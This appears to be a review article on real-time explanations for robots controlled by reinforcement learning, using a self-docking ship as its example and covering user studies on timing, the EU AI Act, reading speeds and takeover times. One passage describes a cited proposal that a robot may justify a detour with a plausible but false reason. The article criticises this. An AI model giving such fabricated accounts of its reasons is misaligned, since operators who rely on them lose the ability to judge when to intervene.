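# Real-time explanations for autonomous robots controlled by reinforcement learning

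## How learned robot policies work and what it means to explain them

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error what to do in each situation. The program, called an agent, acts on its surroundings, receives numerical rewards, and adjusts its behaviour to increase their total. When the agent controls a robot, training produces a policy, which is a rule that chooses the robot's next action based on its current situation. In most recent systems, the policy is a neural network that people cannot understand by inspecting it. Researchers in explainable reinforcement learning look for ways to show, in terms a person can follow, why such an agent acts as it does. Some of their methods are meant to work in real time, while the robot is still acting and a person can still respond.

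A ship that docks itself makes a convenient example. Ella-Lovise Rørvik trained a policy for this task in a 2020 master's thesis, using a simulation of Trondheim harbour in Norway. Gjærum, Rørvik and Lekkas (2022), in *Approximating a deep reinforcement learning docking agent using linear model trees*, and Gjærum, Strümke and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining a Deep Reinforcement Learning Docking Agent Using Linear Model Trees*, then set out to explain what the policy does. The ship starts up to 400 metres from its berth and has to come to rest at a fixed point along the quay without touching anything. Engineers find it hard to write accurate equations for a slow vessel close to walls, which is one reason to let a program learn the task. (The simulator treats the ship as a rigid body with no external forces, so the example is tidier than a real harbour.)

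### One turn of the control loop

A robot controlled by a learned policy repeats a short cycle. It measures its situation, the policy computes an action from the measurements, and the motors carry out the action. The robot is then in a slightly different situation, and the cycle starts again. The time between one action and the next is the control period. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for Broad-XAI* (Dazeley, Vamplew and Cruz, 2021) gives the standard notation, in which the agent receives a state sₜ and selects an action aₜ at step t, then receives a reward rₜ₊₁ and the new state sₜ₊₁ at step t+1.

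The ship's state is a list of nine numbers. Two give the distance to the berth, ahead and to the side, relative to the ship's position and orientation. A third gives the difference between the ship's heading and the heading it should have at the berth. The next three are its forward speed, sideways speed and rate of turn. Another two give the distance and direction of the nearest obstacle, and the last is a flag that records contact with an obstacle. The simulator has these values exactly. A real ship would have to estimate them from sensors, and any explanation phrased in terms of the state would inherit any errors in those estimates.

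The action is a list of five numbers for three thrusters. Two azimuth thrusters at the stern can swivel, so each needs a force (from −70 to 100 kilonewtons) and an angle (from −90 to 90 degrees). A tunnel thruster at the bow pushes only sideways, with up to 50 kilonewtons in either direction. These outputs depend on each other. The angle of a stern thruster makes no difference when its force is zero, and many combinations of the five numbers push the ship in the same way. Gjærum and colleagues point out that this makes the policy harder to explain, since an observer may learn little from a single output about what the ship as a whole is about to do.

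Suppose the ship is 30 metres from the berth, with its heading 20 degrees off and a wall 12 metres to starboard. The policy receives the nine numbers and outputs five, including a 20-kilonewton push to port at the bow. The thrusters respond, the bow begins to swing away from the wall, and one control period later the policy receives nine new numbers.

The reward used in training has four terms in this case. One rewards the agent for being near the berth, and another rewards it for having the right heading once it is near. A third penalises closeness to obstacles, with a very large penalty for contact, which also ends the attempt. With only these three terms, the penalty kept the ship away from the berth, because the berth lies right beside the quay, which is itself an obstacle. The designer therefore added a fourth term that rewards reducing the distance to the berth.

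Training adjusts the policy so as to raise the return, which is the sum of future rewards with later ones counting for less:

rₜ₊₁ + γrₜ₊₂ + γ²rₜ₊₃ + …

The docking agent used a discount rate γ of 0.99. A reward that arrives 100 steps after the next one counts for about 37 per cent of its full value (0.99 to the power of 100), so the ship's current action can depend on distant consequences. The agent was trained with proximal policy optimization, a common method that discourages large changes to the policy in any one update. The policy settled after about 6 million steps, which means at least 2,400 attempts, since each could last at most 2,500 steps.

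After training, the reward affects the ship's behaviour only through the network's weights. The ship's computer feeds the state into the network and sends the result to the thrusters. No step of the calculation has a label such as "avoid the wall" or "line up with the quay".

### Why nobody can read the network

The docking policy is small by current standards. Nine inputs lead to a hidden layer of 400 units, then to a second layer of 400, then to the five outputs. In symbols, with x for the state and a for the action:

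a = tanh(W₃ · ReLU(W₂ · ReLU(W₁x + b₁) + b₂) + b₃)

The W's are tables of weights and the b's are lists of constants. ReLU replaces every negative number with zero, and tanh squeezes each output into the range from −1 to 1, which corresponds to a thruster's working range. With these layer sizes, the network has 166,405 weights and constants.

A patient person could work through the arithmetic for one state by hand, but the result would be a correct list of about 166,000 multiplications and additions that doesn't explain the action. Every hidden unit in the first layer combines all nine inputs, and every unit in the second combines all 400 units of the first, so no single weight stands for "distance to the wall". The ReLU units also switch on and off as the state changes. While the same units stay active, the numbers that go into the final tanh are weighted sums of the nine inputs. A small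 movement of the ship can switch some units and change how the inputs are weighted, so what a reader learns about the network at one spot in the harbour may not hold at the next.

Experts with time can sometimes find out more. Dazeley and colleagues recall move 37, which AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, played in its second game against the champion Lee Sedol. David Silver, a DeepMind researcher, reportedly had no insight into the move until he looked at the program's calculations. A developer at a desk can investigate this way, but it is much less useful to the operator, the person who supervises a running robot and can intervene.

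### What there is to explain

Someone watching the ship may ask about a single action, such as why the bow thruster is pushing to port. They may be more puzzled by a sequence of actions, such as why the ship backed away and came in again, or may want to know how the policy behaves near walls in general. In *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Saulières (2026) sorts the literature by these three targets. He counts 176 works that explain a policy as a whole, 90 that explain a single action and only 13 that explain a particular sequence of actions. He suspects that the gap comes from methods made for classifiers, which sort inputs such as images into categories and have no sequence to explain.

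A classifier treats each image separately, whereas a robot's present state depends partly on what it did a moment ago. Baier, Keane and colleagues argue in *Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making*, an overview presented at the AAAI conference in 2026, that methods borrowed from classifiers don't account for this. Such a method may show which inputs led to an action, but not how the action serves the long-term objective or how the agent expects to deal with the consequences. In the docking case, it could show that the wall to starboard accounts for the push to port, but not that the push begins a turn that ends with the ship lying along the quay.

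A person may also ask about the robot's goal. Dazeley and colleagues distinguish explanations of a reaction, which refer only to the input just received, from explanations that refer to the agent's current objective. In *Explainable Autonomous Robots*, Sakai and Nagai (2021) similarly distinguish two meanings of "why". In their example, a user asks a household robot for a cold fizzy drink, and it heads for the pantry instead of the refrigerator. "Why?" can mean "how come?" (your brother drank the cold one this morning) or "what for?" (so that you can have a cold one when you go out later). They think the second meaning matters more.

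This question is hard to answer for policies trained by reward. Sakai and Nagai observe that making a policy transparent reveals which action the agent takes in which state, but beyond that the agent can only report that the action should maximise the cumulative reward. For the ship, this would be a poor answer even if the operator understood it, because the reward is a sum of four engineered terms, one of which exists mainly to offset a side effect of another. Baier and colleagues accordingly treat the formulation of the task, including its rewards, as needing its own explanation, along with the sequence of decisions and the algorithm that produced them.

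### Kinds of explanation

A post-hoc explanation explains a policy that has already been trained, without changing it. The alternative is to build the explanation in by training a policy that people can read, such as a set of rules, a decision tree or a short equation. The explanation and the policy are then the same object, so they cannot disagree, but such a policy may perform worse. Gjærum and colleagues note that if their readable model of the docking policy were good enough, it could replace the network, and its explanations would be certain to be correct. In their tests, the network still docked the ship better.

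An explanation is local if it concerns one decision and global if it covers the whole policy. Some explanations fall in between and cover a group of similar situations. "The wall caused this push" is local, and "within 15 metres of a wall, the bow thruster pushes away from it" is closer to global. An operator will mostly want local explanations during a manoeuvre, though studying a global one beforehand could make some questions unnecessary.

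Methods also differ in the access they need. A model-agnostic method only feeds states into the policy and records the actions it outputs. A model-specific method uses the policy's internals. Integrated gradients, for instance, needs the derivatives of the network's output with respect to its inputs, so it works only on differentiable models. Model-agnostic methods suit robots whose makers don't give access to the network, but they may have to query the policy many times for each explanation, which takes time.

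A feature attribution assigns each input a share of the credit for an action. For the push to port, it might give half the credit to the distance and direction of the wall, a third to the heading error and the rest to the ship's speed. A high share for speed means that speed strongly influenced the output, though the speed itself may be close to zero. People easily misread it as meaning that the ship is going fast.

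A counterfactual explanation describes how the action would have changed if the state had been different. For example, the bow thruster would have stayed idle if the wall had been 25 metres away instead of 12. The idea comes from settings with a short list of possible actions, where any change of action is clear. The ship's thrusters take continuous values, and almost any change in the state alters them slightly, so someone first has to decide how large a difference counts as a different action.

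A surrogate model is a simpler model that imitates the policy and is used to explain it. The docking researchers used a linear model tree, which divides the possible states into regions and fits a weighted sum of the inputs in each. The network still steers, while the tree receives the same nine inputs and provides the attributions.

Fidelity is how closely an explanation or a surrogate matches what the policy does. The best tree in the second docking paper differed from the network's force on one stern thruster by 3.55 kilonewtons on average, about 2 per cent of that thruster's range. This is close, but it measures only agreement between outputs. The tree can produce nearly the same force as the network for different reasons, and the operator sees the tree's reasons.

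*Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis* (2026) suggests that a true explanation may not be the best one when the purpose is to make users more comfortable with a robot and better able to use it. An explanation they will understand or accept may be preferable, provided that it is plausible enough where people are likely to observe the robot. One of the paper's examples is a service robot that justifies a long detour around a building by saying that Fred told it to go that way last week, which the paper classes as rationalisation after the fact. This seems defensible for a detour but much worse for the ship, where an operator given a plausible but false reason for the push to port may fail to take over when somebody should.

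### The general surveys, and what they report about speed

Saulières's survey, published in October 2026, covers more than 250 papers up to 2024. Much of that work does not transfer easily to a robot like the ship. Of the 54 works he lists that explain an action by the importance of the policy's inputs, 32 use saliency maps, which are heat maps laid over an image to mark the pixels that mattered. Saliency maps need a policy that takes images as input, but the docking policy takes nine numbers. Only five of the 54 works use counterfactual states.

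Testing is also limited. Of 238 papers clearly within the field, 55 compare their explanations with another method's and 55 include a user study. Most published methods therefore have no direct evidence that their explanations help anyone.

Neither of the two recent overviews covers real-time use in much depth. Saulières lists four needs of the field (comparisons between methods, better metrics, user studies and user interfaces) but does not include speed. He discusses computation time as one of several measures in a benchmark for feature attribution. Baier and colleagues ask when an agent should communicate an explanation and observe that it could plan this like any other action, but they leave the question open and set no time limit. In their older survey, Sakai and Nagai go slightly further, noting that a team of humans and robots may have no time for explanations in disaster response,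 whereas a household robot usually has enough. Claims that a method is fast enough for a running robot come from papers on particular systems. In the docking studies, for example, Gjærum and colleagues report that their tree is slow to build but can then supply attributions in real time.

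## When people need an explanation from a robot, and how soon

How quickly a robot has to explain itself depends on what the person is about to do. The operator of a docking ship may have to decide within moments whether to take the controls, so an explanation that arrives after the bow has touched the quay is useless for that decision. The engineer who trained the policy may want the same facts but can study the manoeuvre a week later.

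### Purposes with a deadline

The operator's most urgent question is whether to take over. Gjærum and colleagues describe their docking explanations as a tool for this decision, since the seafarer or operator monitors the policy and steps in to prevent dangerous situations. Suppose the ship pushes its bow to port with a wall close to starboard. If the explanation attributes the action mostly to the wall, the operator has some reason to let the manoeuvre continue. If it attributes the action to the heading error and almost none of it to the wall, the ship may be turning the right way by luck. An operator in doubt can also take over without understanding why the ship is turning, and this is often the safest choice. Explanations therefore help most when an unnecessary takeover would cause problems, for example because the human would have to complete a half-finished turn in a confined space.

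A robot that has stopped, or is about to stop, may need help. *Reactive or Proactive?* (LeMasurier, Gautam and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a factory robot that fails to pick up a screw. A coworker would need to move the container if the screw is too far from the arm, or clear the robot's view if something is blocking it, but the two failures can look the same from outside. The coworker can wait longer for an explanation than the operator can, since a stopped robot is usually harmless, but the work is held up until the problem is fixed, and each wrong guess adds to the delay.

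People also act on mistaken ideas of what a robot can do. *Explaining in Time* (Arnold, Kasenberg and Scheutz, 2021) describes a robot that patrolled a public boardwalk near Los Angeles and advised people not to litter. During a fight nearby, a distressed bystander pressed the robot's buttons to reach the police. The buttons didn't call anyone, and the robot continued on its route. Explaining the robot's purpose would have helped only at the start, while the bystander could still look for another way to get help. The paper suggests that such a robot might state its role before anyone asks.

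Coordination can be just as urgent when people and robots share a path. Arnold and colleagues describe a delivery robot in Pittsburgh that blocked a dropped kerb while waiting for the crossing light, leaving a student in a wheelchair stuck in the street. The student needed the robot to move, so an explanation that it was waiting for the light would have helped only if the student could also have told it to back up. The designers later promised to change the robot's map, but Arnold and colleagues remark that for some people such a correction comes too late.

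An explanation can also help a person correct the robot's objective. In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026), a robot arm asks its user for demonstrations and explains which features of the task its reward leaves underspecified. In a user study with a real arm at a table, the researchers compared explained requests with requests that gave no context. The missing feature was a person in one task and a laptop in the other. The explanation has to arrive before the demonstration begins, but the arm can wait as long as the user likes.

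### Purposes that can wait

Debugging, certification and accident investigation don't require the robot to explain its actions while it is running. A developer looking for errors can replay thousands of simulated dockings and spend hours on each unusual one. A certifier has to judge the policy over all the conditions the ship may encounter, and needs tests and global explanations prepared before it sails. An accident investigator works from records after the event.

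Those records limit what an investigator can explain. For the docking policy, the essential records are the time, nine inputs and five outputs for each control period, plus one copy of the network's weights, which together take little space. With these, an investigator can run the network again, compare its output with the recorded action, and apply methods far too slow to use during a manoeuvre. The ship should also keep its raw sensor data, because the nine inputs alone can't show whether the ship misjudged its distance from the wall. If a display showed the operator explanations, the investigator will want a record of those too, because an explanation computed later may differ from the one the operator acted on.

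*Towards Robots That Meet Users' Need for Explanation* (Stange and Kopp, 2023) describes a social robot that can answer questions about its past behaviour. When the robot starts a new behaviour, it saves a snapshot of the factors that led to the choice. The first version could explain only its current behaviour, and a user study showed that it also needed to answer questions about earlier behaviour. Stange and Kopp then added a searchable memory that includes failed attempts. This robot chooses its behaviour according to explicit internal needs, so its snapshots already contain reasons that people can follow. A snapshot of the docking policy would contain numbers that someone would still have to turn into reasons.

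### Who needs the explanation

Gjærum and colleagues compare the developer with the seafarer or operator. The developer has analytical skills and mathematical tools but may know little about ships. Developers work in a simulator, where failures do no damage, and have only one source of information to follow. They deliberately look for edge cases, and when the policy misbehaves they let it continue to see what happens. Seafarers know the vessel but have no analytical tools. They must also attend to other displays and their own senses, they are at personal risk if the policy fails, and they would prefer never to meet an edge case. Gjærum and colleagues conclude that seafarers need only essential information, in a form they can process quickly, and propose a separate display for each group.

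This analysis is based on roles rather than measurements, and it treats seafarers and operators as one group. Someone supervising the ship from shore would be in no physical danger but could not look over the side or feel the hull move, so they might need more from the explanation than a seafarer on the bridge.

Bystanders and investigators complete the comparison.

| Recipient | Decision | Time available | Likely knowledge |
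|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Whether to take over | Until a takeover can no longer help | The vessel and the task, less often the policy |
| Bystander | Whether to move, wait, help or look for help elsewhere | Often moments, without preparation | Perhaps nothing about the robot |
| Developer | What to change in the policy, the reward or the simulator | Hours to weeks | The policy, less often the task |
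| Investigator | What caused the event and what should change | Weeks to months | The records, with help from experts |

Bystanders are in the hardest position because they have no training, probably no display, and no say in whether to deal with the robot. Arnold and colleagues say that someone who meets a robot in the street or in hospital has no time for a full examination of how it works, but shouldn't get a slogan unconnected to how it decides either. This standard is stricter than the one in *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis*, which accepts a merely plausible account when the aim is to make users comfortable. The stricter standard seems right wherever the listener may act on what the robot tells them.

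### The situations in which people want explanations

*When Do People Want an Explanation from a Robot?* (Wachowiak, Fenn et al., 2024) showed 186 participants 16 videos of seven types of situation. In four videos, the robot succeeded. The other twelve included two each of errors, inabilities (one robot had a broken wrist), poor choices of grasp or path, violations of social norms, uncertainty, and unforeseen circumstances. Participants indicated whether and how they wanted the robot to communicate. An explanation of why the robot had acted as it did was among the two highest-rated responses in every type of situation except success. Other responses, such as apologising or asking for help, suited far fewer situations.

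How strongly people needed an explanation differed significantly between situations, but the researchers found no significant link between people's preferences and personal factors such as their general attitude to robots. Designers can therefore start from the situation without first profiling the user. The study covered only communication after the event, so it can identify which situations call for an explanation but not whether an earlier one would have been better.

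Several of these situations involve surprise. Wang, Calandra and Klös (2025), in *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots*, studied it directly with 33 people from academic institutions. Participants saw a still picture of a kitchen with a robot and read up to six short scenarios. In one example from the paper, a user asks the robot to load cups into the dishwasher, but the robot leaves them on the table and opens the dishwasher first. For each scenario, participants rated their surprise from 1 to 5 and said whether they wanted an explanation.

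Each extra point of surprise multiplied the odds of wanting an explanation by 3.30 (95 per cent confidence interval 1.93 to 5.62). The effect on the probability depends on the starting point. If the fitted model used the ratings as given, about 42 per cent of people who were not at all surprised would want an explanation, about 71 per cent of those one point higher, and about 89 per cent of those in the middle of the scale. The 120 answers came from only 33 people, so they are not independent, and the confidence interval may be too narrow.

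Surprise is an imperfect sign that an operator needs an explanation. A ship that has misjudged its distance from a wall may approach smoothly and look normal until it hits. The operator would not be surprised and so would not ask for an explanation, although this is when one could matter most.

### Before the failure or after it

LeMasurier and colleagues compared explanations given before a failure stops the task with explanations given afterward. In their videos, a mobile robot had to fetch a screw and place it in a caddy to complete a kit of gearbox parts. One of three things went wrong: the bin held no screws, someone moved the bin while the robot was looking for screws, or the caddy was out of reach.

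The robot came in three versions. The baseline version reported only that it could not complete its task. The reactive version waited until an action failed and then named that action, for instance reporting that it could not pick the screw because it could not detect one. The proactive version kept checking the assumptions behind its plan. When one no longer held, it reported the problem and which part of the task it would be unable to do. The study had 186 participants, coincidentally the same number as the other study. Each participant watched three videos, seeing every version and every problem once. They then chose the cause of the failure from a list and answered questions on seven-point scales.

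| Result | Baseline | Reactive | Proactive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct cause, empty bin | 24% | 38% | 63% |
| Correct cause, moved bin | 59% | 57% | 73% |
| Correct cause, caddy out of reach | 33% | 39% | 81% |
| "Explained at an appropriate time" (mean) | 3.76 | 4.35 | 5.52 |
| "Should have explained sooner" (mean, lower is better) | 4.71 | 4.91 | 3.74 |
| Preferred version (participants) | 7 | 49 | 127 |

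The proactive robot did better on every measure, including ratings of trust and intelligence, but it also gave a different reason. A robot that reports an empty bin makes the cause much clearer than one that reports a failure to detect screws, no matter when it speaks. The study therefore can't separate the effects of timing and content. Testing a robot that gave the detailed reason only after the failure would have helped to separate them.

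The timing ratings also mix the effects of timing and content. The baseline and reactive robots spoke at the same point, yet participants rated the reactive robot's timing as significantly more appropriate. People apparently mind a wait less when the explanation is informative. The question about explaining sooner is better evidence about timing, because responses did not differ significantly between the baseline and reactive robots, while participants were clearly more content with the proactive one. This suggests that people do prefer earlier explanations, though how strongly is unknown.

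Several participants also saw a reason for delay. One thought a lag made sense if the robot was trying to solve the problem before reporting it. Trying first avoids some unnecessary calls for help, but a robot that tries everything before reporting a problem may not leave a person enough time to help.

### What videos and written scenarios leave out

The participants in these studies had nothing at stake. They watched or read about a robot and gave their opinion when the researchers asked for it. They could not intervene, and they had no task of their own that an explanation could distract them from. *The Need for Verbal Robot Explanations*, by Han, Yanco and Phillips, also used video. Its 366 participants watched someone tell a robot to hand over a cup that was just out of the robot's reach.

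Asking people whether they want an explanation may also create some of the demand, because saying yes takes little effort. In a live interaction study, Stange and Kopp told participants to ask the robot for explanations, but the participants still hesitated. Perhaps they wanted fewer explanations than the video studies suggest, or perhaps they wanted them but felt awkward or did not know what to ask. The first possibility favours a robot that mostly stays quiet, while the others favour one that volunteers its reasons.

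Videos also can't show how soon an operator needs an explanation, because that depends on when a real decision is due, and none of these studies included one. The robots also differed from the docking ship. Wang and colleagues designed their method for robots with explicit beliefs, goals and plans, and LeMasurier's robot followed a hand-written tree of named steps such as "detect screw". When such a step fails, its name identifies what went wrong. A policy trained by reward has no named steps, so it would need another way to anticipate and describe a failure.

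### The cost of explaining too much

An explanation uses the operator's attention, and a seafarer already watching several displays may have little to spare. Arnold and colleagues note that it can also take computing power from the robot's main task. They compare a robot avoiding obstacles with people walking down a hall, who adjust to each other without comment, and conclude that such a robot probably doesn't need to explain each turn.

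Longer explanations can also be less useful. In the kitchen study, participants rated the usefulness of six kinds of explanation on a five-point scale. The best gave only the circumstances that mattered for the surprising action and averaged 4.38. When the explanation also mentioned a further, redundant action, the average fell to 4.06. Extensive accounts of the robot's beliefs averaged 3.88, and extensive accounts of its intentions averaged 3.34. Explanations with too little information scored lowest, averaging 1.53 when they only named an action and 1.59 when they only named the overall goal. The low score for goals seems to conflict with Sakai and Nagai's view that "what for?" is the more important question. Goals probably scored low because users who have just ordered a robot to clear the table already know its goal.

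Wang and colleagues turned their finding into a rule for when the robot should explain an action. For each action, the robot stores a set of actions that the user would expect next. If the next action is not in the set, the robot explains it and adds it to the set. Designers can fill in obvious sequences beforehand, such as opening a door and going through it, and can keep a separate set for each user. The rule assumes that after one explanation the user will expect the same step next time, which their survey did not test. It also needs a list of distinct actions. The ship's thruster commands are continuous, so somebody would first have to group them into manoeuvres.

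Stange and Kopp found a similar pattern in the effects of explanations. In an online study, 97 participants watched six surprising robot behaviours with spoken explanations. The explanations made every behaviour significantly easier to understand except the one that people already understood best. They also improved opinions of three of the four behaviours that people had disliked, but had no significant effect on opinions of the other three behaviours.

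### What law and standards require

The main European law on the subject is the AI Act of 2024. Article 13 requires high-risk AI systems to be transparent enough for the organisations that use them to interpret their output. Article 14 requires that people can effectively oversee such a system while it is in use, which includes being able to monitor it, interpret its output correctly, override it and stop it. Article 86 gives people a right to a clear and meaningful explanation when certain high-risk systems contribute to decisions that significantly affect them. Article 50 requires that people be told when they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious.

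None of these articles sets a maximum time for explaining an action. Article 50 requires that people be told they are dealing with an AI system by their first interaction at the latest, but this doesn't cover the reasons for what the system does. Article 14 implies a limit, because an interpretation that arrives afterwards can't help anyone oversee a robot while it is in use. But a manufacturer might argue that training, a clear status display and a stop button are enough without explanations of individual actions. The Act does require providers of high-risk systems to keep automatically generated logs for at least six months and to report serious incidents within 15 days of learning of them, or sooner in the most serious cases.

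Many of these duties do not apply yet. An EU amendment to the Act, Regulation 2026/1744, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed the requirements for high-risk systems, including Articles 13 and 14, which had been due to apply from 2 August 2026. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems classed as high-risk because of their use, for example in employment or critical infrastructure, and from 2 August 2028 to systems that are certain regulated products or safety components of them. *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026), a summary by the law firm White & Case, notes that the delay covers only one chapter, so most of Article 50 has applied since August 2026. Article 86 is also outside that chapter, but it depends on the rules for classifying high-risk systems, which the amendment postponed, so it may have little practical effect before December 2027.

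The amendment removed robots that count as machinery from the direct scope of most of the AI Act. It requires the European Commission to write corresponding rules into the separate Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. The Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027, according to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), an account by a French organisation that follows occupational risks in Europe. EUROGIP adds that the effect will depend on what the new rules contain. The transparency and oversight requirements for a factory robot whose learned policy performs a safety function are not yet settled.

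IEEE 7001, a voluntary standard on the transparency of autonomous systems, comes closer to meeting the needs of a person beside a robot. It defines separate sets of transparency levels for users, the public and bystanders, certification bodies, accident investigators, and legal experts. At one level, users can ask the system why it has just done something, and at a higher level they can also ask what it would do in other circumstances. The levels differ in the kind of explanation available but set no maximum delay, so developers who adopt the standard still have to work out how quickly the robot must answer.

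## How much time an explanation may take

Developers can find the time limit for an explanation by counting back from the moment when a person must act. The machine's computation often uses only a small part of this time, because people read and react slowly.

### What real time means

A real-time system must respond before a deadline, which can be long. Vardanega (2015), in *Real-Time Systems*, quotes John Stankovic's 1988 remark that real-time computing is not equivalent to fast computing. Dulac-Arnold, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning*, note that a policy has to produce actions at the system's control frequency. This may allow only milliseconds for a physical robot but minutes for a building's control system. A building controller that always meets a five-minute deadline works in real time, while a robot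 controller that usually takes 5 milliseconds but sometimes overruns its 50-millisecond control period does not.

A deadline is hard if missing it counts as a system failure, and soft if a late result is only less useful. Control loops often have hard deadlines, because a walking robot that receives its next command too late may fall. Most explanations have soft deadlines. For example, a bystander loses little by waiting three seconds instead of one to learn why a delivery robot has stopped. An explanation meant to help an operator take over loses nearly all its value once a takeover can no longer help. But nobody can guarantee how quickly the operator will read it, so designers shouldn't treat it as a safeguard with a hard deadline, and the operator must be able to take over without it.

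A deadline also makes the slowest response more important than the average one. *Fast Multi-Party Open-Ended Conversation with a Social Robot* (2025) describes a talking robot that replied after 1.35 seconds on average, with delays of up to 4.88 seconds. A designer who looked only at the average would wrongly conclude that the robot met a two-second limit. Longer delays than those observed may also occur, because the robot got its words from a language model on a company's servers, and such a connection usually has no guaranteed maximum delay. One remedy is an "anytime" algorithm, which can return a valid result whenever it is interrupted and usually a better one if it has longer. An explainer of this kind could show its best answer so far when the deadline arrives.

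Delay is also different from throughput, which is the amount of work a system completes in a given time. A processor that needs 0.2 seconds to explain one action can explain five actions a second. Four of these processors, each working on a different action, could explain 20 a second, but every explanation would still arrive 0.2 seconds after its action. Higher throughput would help someone who wants a complete record for an investigation, but it would do little for an operator, who can't read 20 explanations a second.

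### The condition for a useful explanation

An explanation can inform a decision during operation only if

detection + computation + presentation + comprehension + reaction ≤ available time

The time available for an explanation runs from the event that calls for it to the last moment when the person can still change the outcome.

| Term | What happens | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | The robot or the person recognises that something needs explaining | The developer, who chooses what triggers an explanation, or the person, if the robot waits for a question |
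| Computation | The explainer works out the reasons | The developer, through the method and the hardware |
| Presentation | The text appears or the speech begins | The interface designer |
| Comprehension | The person reads or listens and takes in the meaning | The interface designer, through length and wording, and the person, through skill and attention |
| Reaction | The person decides, reaches the controls and makes a first effective input | The person, helped by training and the layout of the controls |

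The explanation delay is the total time taken by detection, computation and presentation. With speech, the person starts to understand while the robot is still talking, so the talking time counts only once, under comprehension. Other terms can also overlap, as when an operator reaches for the controls while still reading, so the sum is a cautious estimate that may exceed the actual time.

The available time depends on the robot's speed and surroundings. In an invented example, the docking ship is 12 metres from a wall and moving towards it at half a metre per second. It would reach the wall after 24 seconds, but it needs 4 metres to stop, so the operator has to act within 16 seconds. An explanation that takes 20 seconds to receive and understand would be too late to prevent the collision.

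### A worked illustration

The following figures are also invented for illustration. A robot acts 20 times a second, so its control period is 0.05 seconds. It detects the need for an explanation immediately, computes one in 0.2 seconds, and shows the operator these 20 words: "The bow is turning to port because the wall to starboard is close and the heading is twenty degrees off."

The text appears four actions after the one it explains. At about four words a second, the operator needs five seconds to read it, during which the robot acts another 100 times. The operator therefore finishes reading 5.2 seconds after the action, when the wall may be nearer and the heading error smaller.

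Making the computation ten times faster would reduce the total from 5.2 to 5.02 seconds. Even eliminating the computation time would save less time than the operator spends reading one word. Faster computation matters much more for a method that takes ten seconds, but once a method takes less than a few tenths of a second, further gains are too small for an operator to use.

Shortening the text saves more time. "Turning to port because the wall is close" has eight words and takes two seconds to read, so the operator understands it after 2.2 seconds. But it no longer mentions the heading error. This omission is acceptable if the wall is the main reason for the turn, but misleading if the heading error is the main reason.

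The robot also has to choose which actions to explain. While the operator reads the 20 words, the processor could compute 25 more explanations. If each replaced the last on the screen, the operator would have 0.2 seconds for each, which is too short to read even one word. Explaining a manoeuvre makes more sense than explaining a single thruster command, because "Turning away from the wall" may stay true for the whole turn, while an attribution for one command may be out of date at the next.

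Developers can also increase the available time by having the robot warn the operator earlier, if it can foresee the problem, or by slowing it down. Halving the imaginary ship's speed to a quarter of a metre per second, with equally hard braking, cuts its stopping distance from 4 metres to 1 and gives the operator 44 seconds instead of 16. If a robot can safely stand still, stopping removes the deadline. But a ship in wind or current can't simply stand still, and a robot that stops on a crossing may create a new problem.

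### Reading and listening

The figure of four words a second comes from research on ordinary reading. *How many words do we read per minute* (Brysbaert, 2019) combined 190 studies with 18,573 participants and estimated that adults silently read English non-fiction at 238 words a minute on average. Most adults read between 175 and 300 words a minute, so the 20-word explanation would take them between 4 and 6.9 seconds. Older adults and people reading English as a second language are slower, which matters on ships with international crews.

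Participants in reading studies usually have a text in front of them and little else to do. An operator first has to notice the display and look away from the ship, then judge whether the reason is good. The figures from these studies are therefore best treated as a lower limit on how long an operator needs to understand an explanation.

Speech leaves the operator's eyes free but usually takes longer than reading. Brysbaert gives a rate of 140 to 180 words a minute for audiobooks, so a 20-word explanation would last 6.7 to 8.6 seconds. Listeners can understand faster speech. *A Lingering Question Addressed* (Kuperman, Kyröläinen and colleagues, 2021) compared reading and listening in the same people with matched texts. Comprehension held up at 270 words a minute, about the participants' reading speed, but fell steeply at 315. At 270 words a minute, the 20-word explanation would last 4.4 seconds.

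That speed may be too high for a technical explanation. Brysbaert cites a 1989 experiment by King and Behnke in which people could still answer short-term memory questions about series of numbers and letters when the recording was almost twice as fast, but their comprehension of a formal lecture declined as soon as the speed increased. An operator might thus be able to repeat a rapid explanation without having understood it.

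Working memory also limits an explanation, because people can keep only a few separate items in mind while using them. A spoken list of all nine inputs to the docking policy, with how much each contributed to an action, would probably overload the operator's working memory at any speed. A written list stays on the screen, but the operator would still have to work out which entries matter.

### Taking over

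Research on automated driving offers the most detailed measurements of reaction time. In conditionally automated driving, the car drives itself and the driver may do something else, but must take over on request. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviews 100 articles on this handover and defines takeover time as the interval from the request to the driver's first conscious input, such as turning the steering wheel by more than 2 degrees.

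In one analysis in their review, which covers 520 cases from the literature, mean takeover times ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds across studies and averaged 2.72 seconds. The slowest drivers need much longer than the rest. In *Analysing the effect of gender on the human–machine interaction*, for example, drivers took 3.98 seconds on average, but the slowest took 16.30 seconds. A system that allows only for the average driver therefore gives many people too little time.

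Drivers also need time after their first input to get the car under control. *Examining the Effects of Visibility and Time Headway on the Takeover Risk* reports that drivers took 3.12 seconds on average to press the takeover button and another 3.89 seconds to regain control. One driver took 21.20 seconds to regain control after pressing the button.

Designers therefore allow a time budget, which Liang and colleagues define as the takeover time plus a buffer. Researchers recommend budgets ranging from 5 to 15 seconds. When Liang and colleagues subtracted takeover times from these recommendations, the average buffer was 6 seconds, more than twice the average takeover time of 2.65 seconds in the same studies. Drivers under time pressure can also react quickly but poorly. *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving* cites work by Sanghavi and colleagues in which drivers reacted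 fastest with three seconds' notice but most safely with seven.

These figures leave little time for an explanation. Many studies give the driver 7 seconds to take over. Subtracting the average takeover time of 2.72 seconds leaves 4.28 seconds, enough to read about 17 words if the driver reads before touching the wheel. But in one experiment that Liang and colleagues describe, drivers needed a buffer of at least 4 seconds to keep collisions below the researchers' chosen limit. Subtracting that buffer leaves 0.28 seconds, enough for one word. This calculation is rough because it combines results from different studies, but it suggests that the car should give its reasons for an urgent takeover either before the request or after the driver has regained control.

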